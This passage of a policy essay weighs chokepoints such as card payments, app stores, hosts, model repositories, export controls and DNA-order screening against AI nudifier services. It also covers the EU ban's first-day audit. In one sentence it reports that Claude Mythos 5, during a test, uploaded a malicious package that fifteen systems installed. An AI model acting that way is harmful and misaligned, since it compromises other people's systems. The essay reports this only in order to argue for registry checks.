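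The sites also buy advertising. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 nudifier ads on Meta's platforms in one year. Refusing these ads is one of the easier checks to justify because it harms hardly anyone with a lawful purpose.

Payment complicates the comparison with spam. ISD found that some sites, and most of the nudifier bots on the messaging app Telegram, accept Telegram's in-app currency, which avoids the checks that card companies apply to merchants. But people can buy that currency through Apple's and Google's app stores, which are also chokepoints, and both companies ban nudifiers from their stores.

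An investigator could repeat the 2011 method by buying credits from each site and asking the card issuer where the money went. Regulators or campaign groups would have to make the complaint more often than victims, because a woman who finds a fake picture of herself usually can't tell which site made it, unlike a watchmaker who sees its brand on a shop's front page.

### The EU ban and its first day

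Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, nobody may market such a system in the EU, put it into service or use it there, and companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go to court.

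Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that the ban covers general image tools and chatbots as well as specialist nudifiers, but exempts tools with adequate safeguards against this use. If someone strips the safeguards out of an open model, the law treats the result as a new system and holds that person liable. This addresses a concern raised by the research group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned against making open-model developers liable for every misuse by strangers. This rule works as long as the authorities can identify who made the changes.

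Many operators are anonymous or outside Europe, so the Commission also turned to companies it can reach. On the first day of the ban, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of spreading nudifiers and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such requests can lead to an investigation but don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

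That same morning, reporters at Indicator tried the ten most-visited nudifier websites and found that nine still worked in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

A site may legally stay online if it has good safeguards, so the reporters also tested the sites' safeguards. To avoid using a real person's photo, they uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main precaution seemed to be a box or pop-up where users confirm that they have consent.

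An operator could reply that the woman in the test picture doesn't exist and so couldn't object. Regulators will face the same problem, because testing a site properly means uploading a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests either a legal exemption for tests with pictures people have donated or full access to how the sites process uploads.

One morning is far too short to judge the ban, but the audit gives enforcers a baseline and shows where they might start. The sites still depended on Cloudflare and Google, and Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. At least two sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't recall that model, but Cloudflare, Google and Meta can still decide whom they do business with.

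### Apple's October rule

Apple changed its App Store rules on 16 October, after a year of reports about apps that got around the old ones (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). The first revision lists nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, among the problems that apps with user-generated content must address. The second covers "bait-and-switch" apps, which show Apple's reviewers a harmless purpose and reveal a function such as nudification only after approval.

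In *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, Rijo (2026) compared Apple's announcement with its rules and found the rules softer. In the announcement, Apple tells apps to "proactively prevent and remove" AI intimate imagery. Under the rules, developers who don't fix a problem after notice "may be considered in violation" of Apple's code of conduct. Apple also pointed out that it had long banned nudifiers and hidden features.

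Dozens of nudify apps were in the App Store despite Apple's earlier ban, so better detection matters more than better wording of the rule. An app can pass review and then change its behaviour, so Apple would have to keep testing apps it has approved. The penalty may also help, because a developer who makes such a switch can lose its place in Apple's developer programme as well as the app, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. The developer then has to rebuild more than a single product, as a spammer does after losing a bank account.

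### Should suppliers have a legal duty to check?

Apple adopted its rule voluntarily and can relax it. In their October 2026 brief on deepfakes of politicians, Shultz and colleagues propose legally requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to make such checks. They point out that the toughest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which leaves out the small sites where they found most of the harm.

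The brief also recommends that search engines remove every result from a domain once the authorities have seized it. Now, someone has to request the removal of each page. The brief found that results from seized domains still appeared for 26 members of the European Parliament. For ten of them, the results came from one site that had been gone for almost four months.

The brief suggests "failure to prevent" liability, on the British model, for companies in the supply chain. In Britain, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people who act on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A payment company that served a nudifier would have to show that it had made proper checks. This would stretch the British idea quite far, because a nudifier is the payment company's customer and doesn't act on its behalf.

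The duty would give suppliers a reason to check their customers, which many seem to lack. It could also make them too cautious. A bank that risks a large fine for serving a nudifier, but loses only a few fees by rejecting a lawful business, will reject anything that looks similar. Publishers of erotic art and legal pornography would be the first to suffer. A fair version of the duty would need to give rejected businesses an explanation and a quick appeal. It could start with the sites that regulators have already tested.

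### Repositories, hosts and export controls

Some companies distribute the models. A repository such as Hugging Face can refuse to host an open-weight model built for making fake nudes. This stops newcomers who would have found the model there, but has no effect on anyone who already has a copy.

If 10,000 people download a model before the repository removes it, and one in a thousand reposts it elsewhere, there will be ten new places to get it. The repository can block exact copies by their fingerprint, as platforms do with known images, but further training changes the file and therefore the fingerprint. Removal works best in the first hours, when few people have the model and few outsiders have had time to learn what it can do.

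A company that hosts open models for paying customers has more control, because it can restore the classifiers and account bans that are lost when a model is published. These checks cover a larger share of users when the model is too large for a home computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, while a gaming computer's graphics card has perhaps 8 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Almost everyone who uses the full model therefore needs someone else's machines. But many image models fit on one graphics card, so people can make fake nudes at home without a host.

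Hosts compete across many countries, so a user banned by one can try another. A host that rents out only hardware may not know which model a customer is running. Even so, a host is in a better position than a repository because it can later stop serving a customer it had accepted.

Governments can use export law to try to control who can use a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

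The episode shows how much control a government has over a hosted model, and how many lawful users it can affect by accident. Nobody can switch off published weights, and people who share them abroad won't apply for a licence. American export law also has little power over a model that a Chinese company publishes from China.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open models if they apply at the right chokepoints. Two candidates are the moment before publication and the supply of advanced chips, which Amodei also wants to restrict. Chips are easier to control than model files because every chip has to be made in a factory, while anyone can copy a file. Chip controls may slow a developer training the next large model, but they do very little about models people already have, particularly small ones.

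### DNA orders and other checks that ignore the model

A few checks work the same whether a person used a guarded chatbot, an altered open model or no AI at all. For biological weapons, one such check happens at companies that make DNA to order, because someone who got harmful advice from a model would still need the material. Many of these companies compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

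AI can also make this screening harder. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI protein design tools to produce altered versions of known dangerous proteins. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Some of the screening programs in use missed many of these versions. The team told the programs' makers before publishing, and the makers updated the programs, which then caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still be harmful.

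The repair is encouraging because a few software makers could improve screening at many DNA companies at once. The remaining 3% is hard to interpret because nobody tested whether those proteins would work. Screening was also largely voluntary at the time of the study, so a customer could take a rejected order to a company that didn't screen.

False alarms do relatively little harm here. When an order resembles something dangerous, the company can ask the laboratory what it is for, and a legitimate virologist loses some time. A chatbot that refuses the same virologist has no way to verify the request with the university.

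The systems that AI agents act on can set similar limits. A bank can delay the first large payment to a new recipient, and a code server can protect its branches from deletion, whether the request comes from a person, an AI agent, or an open model with no safeguards. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that fifteen systems installed. If the package registry had held new packages for a day while it scanned them, it might have caught this one before anyone installed it.

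The wait would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, giving attackers more time to use the flaws. A library could reduce these delays by letting established developers skip the wait, but an attacker who stole one of their accounts could then skip it too.

### Ranking the chokepoints

For a service that sells fake nudes, the evidence supports roughly the following order, with the most useful chokepoint first.

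| Chokepoint | Concentration | How easily the service can replace it | Harm to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Two main networks, and few banks that accept risky sellers | With difficulty: days or weeks, and often lost money | Moderate: legal adult businesses may lose accounts |
| App stores | Two companies supply most phones | With difficulty on phones, though a website can serve the same customers | Low to moderate: makers of ordinary photo apps face more checks |
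| Advertising and search | A few very large companies | Partly, through referral schemes and messaging apps | Low |
| Companies that run open models | Many companies in many countries | Easily for small image models, less so for the largest models | Low to moderate |
| Web hosting and sign-in | A few large companies at present | Easily, within days | Moderate if a lawful site goes offline by mistake |
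| Model repositories | One very large site and some smaller ones | Easily once copies exist | Moderate: researchers lose access to models |
| Domain registrars | Hundreds | Within minutes, for a few dollars | Low |

Payment comes first because it has the best evidence, although that evidence is about fifteen years old and concerns other goods. Cryptocurrency was a poor substitute for cards in 2012 and may be a better one now. New test purchases would show how much of the nudifiers' income still comes through cards.

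Cutting off payment would also affect people who use these sites without paying. Six of the sites that Indicator tested gave away a free result, presumably to attract paying customers. An operator with no income has little reason to pay for the computers that generate free results.

App stores and advertising rank highly for a different reason. They bring in people who might not have gone looking for a nudifier, as X's editing button for Grok seems to have done. Checks there won't stop a determined user, who will find a website anyway.

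The table leaves out DNA companies because they guard against a different harm. They would do well on the same three tests, since relatively few companies make DNA to order, most customers can't easily make their own, and a false alarm usually causes only a delay.

### What no company sees

Every chokepoint in the table depends on someone running a service. Suppose a man downloads an image model, makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own computer and keeps it there. He pays nobody and uses no app store. The repository records one more download among thousands, and no host receives his request for the image. Since he never posts the picture, platforms have nothing to match or remove.

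If he later sends the picture to a friend, a platform or phone may be able to check it, and the colleague may eventually hear about it. Until then, others can discover it only by seeing his screen or searching his computer. In Britain, he committed a crime by making it, but the police can't act until they learn that it exists.
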